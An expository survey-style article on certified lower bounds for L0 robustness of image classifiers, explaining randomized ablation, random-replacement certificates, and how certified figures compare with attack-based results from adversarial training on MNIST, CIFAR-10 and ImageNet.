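# Certified lower bounds on L0 robustness of neural networks, and how they compare with adversarial training

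## The smallest number of pixels that changes a prediction

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers measure the size of the alteration in several ways. Under the most studied measures, the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount. In an L0 attack, the attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, even from black to white. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical examples.

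For any classifier and image, there is a smallest number of pixels whose change alters the label. This number is usually infeasible to compute for networks of practical size, so researchers bound it from below and above. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change of up to r pixels alters the label. It comes either from a vote over many partly erased copies of the image (randomized ablation) or from a verifier, a program that analyses the network itself. An attack gives an upper bound, because the smallest number can be no larger than the number of pixels changed in any image that fools the classifier. Adversarial training, a widely used defence, trains a network on attacked images, and the robustness figures for such networks mostly come from attacks. Figures from attacks and certificates are easy to confuse because both count pixels.

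### Two bounds on a six-pixel image

Let x be an image with V pixels. Each pixel has one brightness value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), or three such values if the image is in colour. The network gives every class a score, and the predicted label f(x) is the class with the highest score. The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ, regardless of how much they differ. An attacker with a budget of ρ pixels may change up to ρ pixels of x to any values between 0 and 1.

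The minimal adversarial perturbation, m(x), is the smallest budget that lets the attacker change f(x). *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the new label with the true one, so an image that the network already gets wrong has a minimum of zero. The two conventions agree on images that the network gets right.

A greyscale image of 2 by 3 pixels has brightnesses 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A classifier labels an image "light" if its total brightness exceeds 2.2 and "dark" otherwise. This image has a total brightness of 4.1, so the classifier labels it "light".

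No pixel can lose more than 1, so one change leaves a total of at least 3.1, and the answer stays "light". For two changes, the same bound guarantees only 2.1, which is too low, so this quick certificate gives a radius of 1. An unskilled attacker might blacken the pixels one by one, starting with the dimmest. The total then falls to 3.6, 3.0, 2.4 and 1.7, and the fourth change flips the answer. So m(x) is at least 2 and at most 4.

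Both bounds can improve. A pixel can lose only the brightness it has, so two changes remove at most 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and leave 2.4. This is too little to change the prediction, so the certificate rises to 2. An attacker who starts with the brightest pixels removes 2.4 with three changes and changes the prediction. The lower and upper bounds now agree, so m(x) is exactly 3.

In general, if r is the certified radius and a is the size of the smallest successful attack, then r + 1 ≤ m(x) ≤ a. The lower bound is r + 1 because the certificate also rules out changes to exactly r pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described both proofs and attacks. They judged proofs much harder, but warned that weak attacks give an upper bound of little use. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, described the two approaches as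 over-estimating and under-estimating the same quantity. A failed proof is ambiguous, like a failed attack. When a certificate stops at r, either some change to r + 1 pixels changes the label or the method is too loose to prove that none does. In the toy example, the first certificate stopped at 1 because the method was too loose.

### Why the exact number is hard to find

In the toy example, the score was a plain sum, so the most damaging pair of changes consisted of the two most damaging single changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) use the general form of this fact in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. An attacker who can change up to t pixels of x minimizes a linear function by making the t single-pixel changes that reduce it most. In a trained network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so sorting pixels by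 their individual effects may not identify the most damaging set.

Trying every set of pixels is also infeasible, even on the small images that most of this research uses. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a replacement with the same size, format and training/test split, showing fashion products in ten categories. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet contains more than 14 million labelled photographs. Robustness research generally uses a selection of them with 1,000 classes, resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

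In a 28 by 28 image, which has 784 pixels, there are 306,936 ways to choose two pixels and about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FOCUSBRANCH*). In an ImageNet image with 50,176 pixels, there are roughly 2.6 × 10²¹ ways to choose five. The attacker can also choose a new value for each pixel. With the usual 256 grey levels, each set of five pixels can be recoloured in about 1.1 trillion ways.

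The network's gradient (the rate at which the score responds to a small change in each pixel) is a fair guide to what an attack can achieve when the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. But an L0 attacker can change a pixel from one end of its range to the other, so the gradient at the starting point may predict the result badly.

The set of permitted images is also not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Suppose the budget in the toy example is one pixel. Blackening either the first or the second pixel is allowed, but the image halfway between those two results has both pixels at half their brightness, so it differs from the original in two places and exceeds the budget. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's illustration with three pixels, of which any two may change, the permitted images form three flat sheets that cross at the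 original, and images between the sheets are not permitted. For larger images, the number of sheets is the number of ways to choose which pixels change.

The standard tools for both verification and attack rely on convexity. Most fast verifiers enclose the permitted images in a simple convex shape and prove that the label is constant over all of it. A box, the obvious shape, fails when the attacker may pick any pixel, because the smallest box around the permitted images then contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step that raises the network's error and then returns to the nearest permitted image. Zhong and Liu report that under an L0 budget it very often gets stuck at a poor solution.

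Cinà and colleagues cite the search for a minimal L0 perturbation as NP-hard, and Li and colleagues, whose survey mostly covers distances other than L0, give exact verification of neural networks as NP-complete. For both problems, the running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case. Some cases are still tractable, and Deng and colleagues can often determine within minutes whether changing five pixels would change a small network's prediction.

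### Three ways to summarise a test set

A certificate or an attack applies to one image, so researchers summarize a classifier by combining the results on many test images into a single number. Three such numbers are common. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, explain their measures with a list of five certificates: N/A, N/A, 1, 2 and 3. "N/A" means that the classifier mislabels the unmodified image, whereas a certificate of 0 means that it labels the image correctly but has no guarantee against even a one-pixel change. The last column below adds invented attack results for the same five images.

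| Image | Certified radius | Smallest successful attack | What follows for m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N/A | 0 | already wrong |
| B | N/A | 0 | already wrong |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | exactly 3 |
| E | 3 | 9 | between 4 and 9 |

Certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Images C, D and E meet this condition at r = 1, so certified accuracy is 60%. It falls to 40% at r = 2, 20% at r = 3, and 0% for larger r.

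Median certified robustness is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least one half, which here is 1. Excluding the two misclassified images and taking the median of the other three would give 2. This choice makes a large difference on harder datasets. One of Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifiers labelled 61% of 400 test images correctly. They report a median of 16 pixels over all the images and 33 over the correctly labelled ones.

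Empirical robust accuracy at a budget ρ is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when a particular attack can change up to ρ pixels. At ρ = 2, the classifier still labels C, D and E correctly, so its robust accuracy is 60%. At ρ = 3 the attack succeeds on D, which lowers the accuracy to 40%, and at ρ = 4 it also succeeds on C, which lowers it to 20%.

The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and the empirical figure. At two pixels it is either 40% or 60%, depending on image C, which nobody has proved robust or successfully attacked. Better attacks and proofs can only narrow the range, by lowering the empirical figure or raising the certified one.

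This bracketing works only if both figures describe the same classifier, the same images and the same budget, so the certified accuracy of one network can't be paired with the empirical robust accuracy of another. Levine and Feizi report both kinds of figure for a single model. Their best MNIST classifier has a median certified robustness of 8 pixels, while the attack they ran against it needed a median of 31. The two figures are not perfectly matched, because the attack was slow and they ran it on only 275 test images. They also counted the attack as a success when the classifier declined to answer, which can only make the 31 smaller. The gap is still wide, and it is unclear whether the proof is loose or the attack is weak.

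### Pixels or colour channels

A pixel in a colour image has three values, one for each of its red, green and blue channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of these values changes, as do Levine and Feizi, and Zhong and Liu. Other work counts each value separately, including the attacks that Cinà and colleagues compare. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels under the first rule and 3,072 separate inputs under the second. The two rules give the same count for greyscale images, such as those in MNIST.

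With three channels per pixel, an attacker with a budget of 24 pixels may change up to 72 channel values, so a pixel budget allows more changes than a channel budget of the same size. A guarantee against r changed pixels also covers r changed channels, since r channels lie in at most r pixels. A guarantee against r changed channels covers only r/3 changed pixels, rounded down, so a one-channel guarantee does not cover even one whole pixel.

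Accuracies measured by counting changed pixels cannot be converted into accuracies measured by counting changed channels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls the two settings "not directly comparable", and its CIFAR-10 results support this. It reports attacks on two networks, one adversarially trained against changes of small Euclidean length (L2) and the other against changes with a small sum of absolute values (L1). When the attack could change 24 pixels, the error rates were 85.7% for the L2 network and 81.0% for the L1 network. When it could change 24 channels, they were 63.4% and 38.3%. Counting channels instead of pixels lowered both rates and widened the gap between the networks from under five percentage points to about twenty-five.

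### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form in which most later work states it. Let θ stand for the network's weights, y for the true label of x, and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Training then seeks

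minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues used L∞ budgets, which let every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount. For L0, S is the set of changes that alter at most ρ pixels and keep all values in range.

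Mądry and colleagues point out that solving the inner maximization problem exactly, and finding a small loss on every image, would guarantee robustness on those images. In practice, researchers use an attack to approximate the maximum, both during training and when they test the finished network. The robust accuracy they measure for an adversarially trained network therefore doesn't rule out changes that would fool the network but that the attack did not find.

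The reliability of such a measurement depends on the attack, and attacks are less reliable under L0 than under L∞. Mądry and colleagues started their L∞ attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods could not find much higher losses. Under L0, Croce and colleagues found that results varied widely between attacks. When 24 pixels could be changed, their L2-trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 40.7% under an older search attack, 31.3% under an L0 version of projected gradient descent, and 14.3% under their own random search. The older attack alone would have made the network look almost three times as robust as the random search showed it to be.

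New attacks have broken defences before. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks, including one for L0, that succeeded on every image.

The choice of S, the set of allowed perturbations, matters as much as the strength of the attack. In an MNIST comparison that Levine and Feizi reproduce, an L0 attack changed an ordinary network's prediction by altering a median of 9 pixels, but a median of 4 was enough for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes.

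## Certificates from votes on partly erased images

An attacker who can change only a few pixels can't affect a copy of the image with those pixels erased. Randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2019, uses this fact. A neural network labels many copies of the image, each with almost all of its pixels erased at random, and the classifier returns the label with the most votes. If the winning label leads by enough, the few copies that still contain an attacked pixel can't change the result.

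The method is a form of randomized smoothing. Most randomized smoothing methods add random noise to every pixel, which works well against small changes spread across the image. An L0 attacker can change one pixel by far more than the noise does, but erasing that pixel removes the change whatever its size. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the two approaches on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They converted a guarantee based on Gaussian noise, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, into a number of pixels. Even at the best of five noise levels, it certified 11.8% of the images against one changed pixel and none against four. Erasing pixels, known as ablation, certified 70.4% against one and 64.6% against four.

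### From one image to a vote

Let d be the number of pixels in the image x, and k the number that each copy keeps. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose k of the d pixels at random, with every set of k pixels equally likely.
2. Replace all the other pixels with a symbol that means "erased".
3. Let the base classifier f, an ordinary neural network, label the result.
4. Repeat with new random choices and count the labels. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent one.

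The vote share p_i(x) is the fraction of all possible copies that f assigns to class i. Real images have too many possible copies to classify them all. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, put the number of ways to keep 45 of MNIST's 784 pixels at about 4 × 10⁷³. A program therefore estimates the shares from a random sample, typically using 1,000 copies to find the leading class and 10,000 more to bound its share from below. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence (95% in the 2019 experiments) instead of with certainty. The derivations below use the true shares.

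The six-pixel image from the previous section has brightnesses 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the original classifier labeled an image "light" if its brightnesses added up to more than 2.2. With k = 2 there are only 15 copies, one for each pair of pixels, so we can count every vote. Suppose the base classifier labels a copy "light" when its two visible pixels add up to more than a third of 2.2, or about 0.73. Even the dimmest pair adds up to 1.1, so all 15 votes are "light".

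Each pixel appears in 5 of the 15 copies. An attacker who changes one pixel can turn at most 5 votes, so "light" still wins by at least 10 to 5 and the certified radius is at least 1. For any two pixels, 9 copies contain at least one of them, which is a majority, so changing two pixels can flip the answer. In this example, after the attacker blackens the two brightest pixels, none of those 9 copies adds up to more than 0.7, and "dark" wins by 9 to 6.

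It takes three pixel changes to fool the original classifier, which adds up all six pixels, but two to fool the voting classifier. A voting certificate therefore applies only to g, not to f or any other network that takes the whole image as input.

### Teaching a network to read erased images

The network must distinguish an erased pixel from a black one, since black is a legitimate brightness and often informative. Levine and Feizi therefore double the number of channels. They store a greyscale pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so white becomes (1, 0), black (0, 1) and medium grey (0.5, 0.5). An erased pixel is (0, 0). The two numbers sum to 1 for every real brightness and to 0 for an erased pixel, so the code for an erased pixel does not resemble one shade more than another. Colour images likewise get six channels instead of three. The exact code matters little, since filling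 erased pixels with the average pixel value worked almost as well.

The base classifier must classify images that lack most of their pixels (94% on MNIST with k = 45), so Levine and Feizi train it on randomly erased images, with the same k as at test time. They erase the same positions in every image of a training batch to save time. They use a small convolutional network for MNIST and two standard image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The standard networks are modified only to accept the extra input channels.

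Unlike adversarial training, this method does not use attacks during training. The proof uses only the votes, not the network's weights or structure, which is why the method scales to ImageNet.

### How far a few pixels can move the vote

Suppose an attacker turns x into x′ by changing a set D of at most ρ pixels. Let T be the random set of k pixels that a copy keeps. Either T contains none of the changed pixels, in which case T misses D, or it contains at least one, in which case T hits D. The vote share of any class i splits accordingly:

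p_i(x) = Pr[f answers i and T misses D] + Pr[f answers i and T hits D].

The same equation holds for x′. When T misses D, the two images agree on every visible pixel, so their erased copies are identical and f gives both the same label. The first term is therefore the same for x and x′. The second term can differ, but in both equations it lies between 0 and the probability that T hits D, so the two vote shares differ by at most that probability.

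Its size is a matter of counting. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(d, k) possible sets T, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid ρ given pixels. Hence

|p_i(x′) − p_i(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

If the attacker changes fewer than ρ pixels, the probability of a hit is lower, so the bound holds for any change of up to ρ pixels.

If class i receives a share of the votes above 0.5 + Δ on the original image, its share stays above 0.5 on every image the attacker can produce, so no other class can overtake it. The certified radius is the largest ρ for which the share on the original image exceeds 0.5 + Δ.

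Levine and Feizi also prove a version that requires the leader's share of the votes to exceed every other class's share by more than 2Δ. With the true shares, this condition is never harder to meet than the majority rule, because the runner-up can hold at most what the leader leaves over. It is much easier to meet when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. They still used the majority rule in their experiments because it requires estimating only one share.

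### The ceiling on the certified radius

When k and ρ are both small compared with d, Δ is roughly kρ/d, because each of the k pixels kept in a copy has probability ρ/d of being a changed one. For MNIST with k = 45, each further pixel in the budget therefore adds between three and six percentage points of the vote to Δ. The exact values are as follows.

| Changed pixels ρ | Δ | Vote share needed |
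|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| 9 | 0.414 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.448 | 0.948 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.511 | more than 1 |

In the last row, 12 pixels are changed and more than half of all copies contain at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. The largest possible certificate with k = 45 is therefore 11 pixels, for any network and any image.

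The same reasoning gives a ceiling on the certifiable ρ for any d and k. Even a unanimous vote has a share of only 1, so a certificate requires Δ < 0.5, and more than half of the copies must miss all the changed pixels. The probability of a miss is a product of ρ factors, (1 − k/d)(1 − k/(d − 1)) and so on, which is at most (1 − k/d)^ρ ≤ e^(−kρ/d). It can exceed one half only if ρ is smaller than (ln 2) · d/k, or about 0.69 d/k. Halving the number of visible pixels, k, therefore roughly doubles the ceiling.

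For CIFAR-10, where images have d = 1,024 pixels, keeping k = 75 of them limits the largest possible certificate to 9 pixels, which requires 99.7% of the votes. A 20-pixel certificate is possible only if k is 34 or less, so the network would have to classify images from about 3% of their pixels. For ImageNet, with d = 50,176, the largest possible certificates are 69 pixels for k = 500, 34 for k = 1,000 and 17 for k = 2,000.

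Levine and Feizi's later experiments provide a check on this arithmetic. They studied patch attacks, in which the attacker rewrites one small square, and used plain ablation as a baseline against 5-by-5-pixel squares. Ablation ignores the shape of the attacked region, so the baseline's certified accuracies hold against any 25 changed pixels. By the formula, a 25-pixel certificate needs k of at most 21 on MNIST and at most 27 on CIFAR-10.

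On MNIST, certified accuracy at 25 pixels was 7.6% with k = 5, 4.3% with k = 15 and 0.1% with k = 20, where an image needs 98% of the votes to be certified. With k = 25 it was exactly zero, although that classifier labelled 93% of the unmodified images correctly. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 25 pixels was 13.3% with k = 25 and zero with k = 50 and above.

### Whether a better proof could do more

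The proof allows for the worst case, in which every copy that contains a changed pixel switches its vote. Real networks are unlikely to behave that way, since one changed pixel among 45 will often not change the label. A more careful argument might therefore yield larger certificates from the same votes.

Jia and colleagues prove that the runner-up version of the certificate is tight for an ordinary one-label prediction if nothing is known about the base classifier except its vote shares. For any number of changed pixels larger than the certificate covers, some base classifier has exactly the observed shares, yet its leader loses the vote or ties. One such classifier f votes for the leader on every copy of the original image that contains at least one of the pixels the attacker will change, and for the runner-up on every copy that contains a changed pixel. The attack then moves exactly Δ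 of the vote from the leader to the runner-up.

Their certificate improves slightly on the original because a vote share must be a whole number of copies divided by C(d, k) and can be rounded to such a value. The improvement was negligible on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ceiling does not change, because even a unanimous leader has a lead of 1 over a runner-up with no votes, which exceeds 2Δ only if Δ is below one half.

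Larger certificates therefore require either some knowledge of how the base classifier reacts to changed pixels or another way of making the copies. On MNIST, the attack on the k = 45 classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels, almost three times the certificate's ceiling of 11, so better votes alone could not have closed the gap between the two.

### Choosing how many pixels to keep

The designer's main choice is k, and Levine and Feizi trained a separate classifier for each of many values. The table shows some of their results. The last two columns, which follow from the formula for Δ, give the vote share an image needs for a certificate as large as the median and the largest certificate possible for that k.

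| Dataset | k | Accuracy on unmodified images | Median certified robustness | Share needed for that median | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 0.50 | 52 |
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 0.57 | 26 |
| MNIST | 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 0.74 | 17 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 0.88 | 11 |
| MNIST | 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 0.93 | 8 |
| MNIST | 80 | 98.4% | 5 | 0.92 | 6 |
| MNIST | 95 | 98.7% | 5 | 0.98 | 5 |
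| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 0.64 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74.2% | 7 | 0.80 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 0.91 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.9% | 6 | 0.96 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 125 | 83.3% | 5 | 0.98 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 0.97 | 4 |

The best median on MNIST is 8 pixels, reached at both k = 40 and k = 45. Levine and Feizi prefer k = 45 because its accuracy is slightly higher, at 96.7%. On CIFAR-10 the best median is 7 pixels, reached at both k = 50 and k = 75, and accuracy is again higher at the larger k (78.3%). Smoothing greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the same kind of network labels 93.0% of the images correctly without it.

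Accuracy rises with k throughout, but the median certificate rises and then falls because increasing k has two opposing effects. When the copies keep more pixels, the network classifies more of them correctly, which raises the correct class's vote share. But more of the copies also contain a changed pixel, which raises the vote share needed for a certificate of a given size.

On MNIST, the vote share needed to certify 8 pixels is 69% at k = 20, 77% at k = 30, 88% at k = 45 and 97% at k = 60. At k = 65, no share is enough. The medians also give a rough estimate of the share a typical image attains, which must lie between the share needed to certify the median number of pixels and the share needed to certify one more. This range is about 57–60% for k = 20, 74–77% for k = 30, 88–91% for k = 45 and 93–97% for k = 60.

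Between k = 20 and k = 30, the typical share grows by about 17 points while the requirement for 8 pixels grows by only 8, so the larger k is better. Between k = 45 and k = 60, the requirement grows by more than 9 points, but the typical share is already around 90% and has little room to grow. Levine and Feizi explain the turning point similarly: once the base classifier labels a large majority of copies correctly, extra pixels no longer add enough votes.

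On CIFAR-10 with k = 100, 125 or 150, the median certificate equals the ceiling. At least half of the test images already have the largest certificate that the formula permits, so a perfect base classifier would not raise the median. For small k, divided votes limit the median instead. With k = 25, the formula permits certificates of up to 27 pixels, but the median is 6.

Any improvement in the network would therefore have to come at small k, where the CIFAR-10 base classifiers overfit. With k = 25, ResNet18 labelled 83.2% of erased training images correctly, but only 57.7% of erased test images. With k = 75, the figures were 99.3% and 74.1%. Levine and Feizi had not expected the network to memorize the training set, because it is hardly ever trained on the same erased copy twice and never on a complete image. The larger ResNet50 reached only 75.2% on erased test images at k = 75. Accuracy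 on erased test images is also the average vote share of the correct class, so raising it would directly enlarge the certificates.

### ImageNet, where the formula sets the limit

On ImageNet, the votes on correctly labelled images are nearly unanimous. The medians below cover only those of Levine and Feizi's 400 images that each classifier labelled correctly, so they are much higher than the medians over all images.

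| k | Accuracy | Median certificate, correctly labelled images | Share needed for that median | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 63 | 0.97 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 33 | 0.99 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 16 | 0.98 | 17 |

With k = 1,000 or 2,000, the typical correctly labelled image has a certificate one pixel below the largest possible, and with k = 500 it is six below. The size of these certificates therefore depends much more on k than on the quality of the network or the difficulty of the images. The medians of 63, 33 and 16 differ mostly because the ratio d/k differs, so they do not show that the first classifier learned to resist attack four times as well as the last.

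Which images get a certificate still depends on the network. Jia and colleagues tested certification on 500 ImageNet images with k = 1,000 and found that certified accuracy barely changed with the budget at small budgets. With the original estimation method, it was 60.2% at one pixel and 58.6% at five. A certificate requires 52% of the votes at one pixel and 60% at five, so hardly any correctly labelled images had vote shares between those thresholds. On CIFAR-10, with k = 50, certified accuracy fell from 70.4% at one pixel to 61.0% at five.

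Reducing k raises the ceiling but lowers accuracy. Going from 2,000 visible pixels to 1,000 doubles the ceiling and lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or six of the 400 images. Going from 1,000 to 500 doubles the ceiling again and lowers accuracy by more than eight points. Without smoothing, a ResNet50 of the same design labels about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, about 14 points more than the most accurate of the three smoothed classifiers.

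ImageNet's certificates cover many more pixels than MNIST's (33 compared with 8), but a much smaller share of the image (less than 0.07% compared with about 1%). The ceiling also explains this difference. As a fraction of the image, the ceiling is about 0.69/k, where k is the number of pixels left unerased, and a network needs to see far more pixels to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object than ten digits.

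### What ablation has reached since 2019

The medians of 8 and 7 pixels date from 2019, and the runner-up rule has since raised both to 10. The higher medians come from *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), which ran ablation with Jia and colleagues' certificate as a baseline for its own method, using up to 100,000 copies per image.

On MNIST the best result came with k = 25, at an accuracy of 93.1%. The 2019 classifier with k = 25 had practically the same accuracy but a median certificate of only 5 pixels. The networks are evidently of similar quality, so most of the gain probably comes from the runner-up rule. With k = 25, certifying 10 pixels takes 78% of the votes under the majority rule, but only a 56-point lead under the runner-up rule, such as 67% to 11%. When a network sees only 25 pixels of a digit, its wrong guesses spread over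 several other digits, and the majority rule counts them all as votes for a single rival.

On CIFAR-10 the best setting was k = 15, lower than any value in the 2019 sweep, and accuracy fell to 64.7%. This classifier's median robustness was three pixels higher than that of the k = 75 classifier, but its accuracy was almost 14 points lower. The newer rule also helps at larger budgets. At 24 changed pixels, it certified 37.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 29.0% under the original rule. Certification on a desktop graphics card took an average of 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.7 seconds per MNIST image.

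Ablation does better on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) reports a median of 16 pixels on Fashion-MNIST under Levine and Feizi's original certificate, twice the MNIST median. By the formula, a 16-pixel certificate on a 784-pixel image requires k to be 32 or less. Fashion-MNIST may do better because a shirt or a boot fills much of the frame, so a few dozen scattered pixels reveal its outline, while a digit is made of thin strokes that most random pixels miss.

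## Random replacement, fixed partitions and other voting certificates

A voting certificate can use any method of making copies of an image, not just erasing pixels, as long as changing a few pixels can change only a limited share of the votes. Replacing pixels with random values has produced smaller certificates than ablation. Assigning each of many small networks its own fixed set of pixels has produced larger ones, which also hold with certainty because the vote involves no randomness.

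### Overwriting pixels instead of erasing them

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) introduced random replacement at about the same time as ablation was developed. The method makes random copies of an input whose values each have K + 1 possible levels, so K = 255 for an ordinary photograph and K = 1 for a black-and-white image. In each copy, a value keeps its original level with probability α and takes each of the other K levels with probability β = (1 − α)/K. As in ablation, the base classifier labels the copies and the majority label becomes the prediction. But the copies have no symbol for "erased", so the base classifier has no marker of which values are original.

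The original and attacked images can now produce exactly the same copies, but with different probabilities. The proof uses the ratio of these probabilities.

1. Take an attacked image x′ that differs from x in r values. For every possible copy z, divide the probability that x produces z by the probability that x′ produces z.
2. Sort the copies from the highest ratio to the lowest.
3. Let p be the winning label's vote share on x. Go down the list and assign the label to one copy after another until their probabilities under x add up to p.
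4. Add up the probabilities of the same copies under x′. The total is the smallest share that the label can have on x′.

Copies with a high ratio come first because they use up the most of p while contributing the least on x′. If the total in step 4 is above one half, no attack of size r can change the answer. One calculation covers every such attack because the total depends on r and not on which values differ. No proof that uses only p can guarantee a higher total, because a base classifier that votes as in step 3 would have exactly the share p on x.

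For black-and-white images with α = 0.8, suppose the attacker turns one white pixel of x black to produce x′. That pixel is white in 80% of the copies of x and 20% of the copies of x′, a ratio of 4. It is black in 20% and 80% of them, a ratio of 1/4. In the worst case, the label's votes include every copy with a white pixel, which gives it 0.8 of the vote on x but only 0.2 on x′. It needs another 0.3 on x′ to reach one half. Because of the 1/4 ratio, copies with a black pixel that add 0.3 on x′ add only 0.075 on x. A one-pixel certificate therefore requires more than 87.5% of the vote on x.

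For two to six changed pixels, the same calculation gives required shares of 96.9%, 99.2%, 99.3%, 99.7% and 99.9%. The required share stays below 100% for any budget smaller than the whole image, so this method, unlike ablation, has no fixed limit on the budget it can certify. But a program has to estimate the share from a sample, and no sample of practical size can establish a share of 99.9999%.

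Lee and colleagues tested the method on MNIST after rounding every pixel to black or white. Certified accuracy was 92.1% at one pixel, 77.4% at two, 53.9% at three, 52.4% at four and 35.7% at five, so the median certified radius was four pixels. The small drop between three and four pixels may come from the proof, since the share of votes needed with α = 0.8 also barely rises between them.

They also certified the same network on the same images with an older proof for Gaussian noise, which applies because flipping pixels at random is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise and rounding the result. Changing only the proof lowered the share of images certified at four pixels from 52.4% to 11.9%.

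On ImageNet, the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Lee and colleagues used exact large integers. Each combination of α and r took about four days, compared with less than a second for MNIST. The results do not depend on the network, however, so one table can be used for every ImageNet classifier.

### Why erasing works better than overwriting

Levine and Feizi compared the median certified robustness of ablation with that of Lee and colleagues' method. On MNIST, the median was 8 pixels for ablation and 4 for Lee and colleagues' method. On ImageNet, it was 16 pixels for ablation and 1 for the other method.

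The MNIST medians measure robustness to the same attacks, even though only Lee and colleagues rounded the pixels. Rounding can be treated as the classifier's first step, and changing r grey pixels then changes at most r rounded ones. The ImageNet medians use different units, because Lee and colleagues counted colour channels, and each pixel has three. Their certificates covered 53.8% of the images against one changed channel but only 33.8% against three, so their median in whole pixels is 0. Sampling does not explain the gap between the two groups' medians. When Levine and Feizi repeated their certification with Lee and colleagues' larger samples and stricter confidence level, their medians did not change.

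Their explanation is that an erased image carries more information than an overwritten one. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 channel values. To certify one changed channel, random replacement with α = 0.1 needs 59.6% of the vote. Ablation needs the same share if it keeps 14,521 values (9.6%), so its base classifier sees slightly fewer genuine values than it would under random replacement. But the kept values carry eight bits each, or 116,168 bits in total, while an overwritten copy carries only about 50,590 bits about the original image.

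The difference arises mostly because the base classifier receives no indication of which values are genuine. If the genuine values were marked, a tenth of the values at eight bits each would provide 0.8 bits per channel. Uncertainty about which tenth is genuine reduces this by about 0.47 bits.

Levine and Feizi assume for simplicity that all images are equally likely, which is not true of photographs. Their calculation also covers only one budget, and the result can reverse for black-and-white pixels. With α = 0.8, a four-pixel certificate requires 99.3% of the vote, and random replacement preserves 0.28 bits per pixel. Ablation with the same vote requirement could keep about 16% of the pixels, or 0.16 bits per pixel. Counting bits therefore does not fully explain ablation's lead on MNIST. Images with erased pixels may also be easier for a network to learn from. In Levine and Feizi's illustration,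 a digit with 85 genuine pixels is still recognizable when the rest are a uniform grey, but hard to make out when they are noise.

### How much the general proof misses

Like ablation's certificate, Lee and colleagues' allows for the worst possible base classifier, so a particular network may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Black-and-white MNIST images are small enough that Lee and colleagues could test every possible change to one or two pixels. The smoothed classifier withstood all one-pixel changes on 95.4% of the images and was certified to do so on 92.1%. For two-pixel changes, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%, so about 15% of the images were robust to two changes but had no certificate for them.

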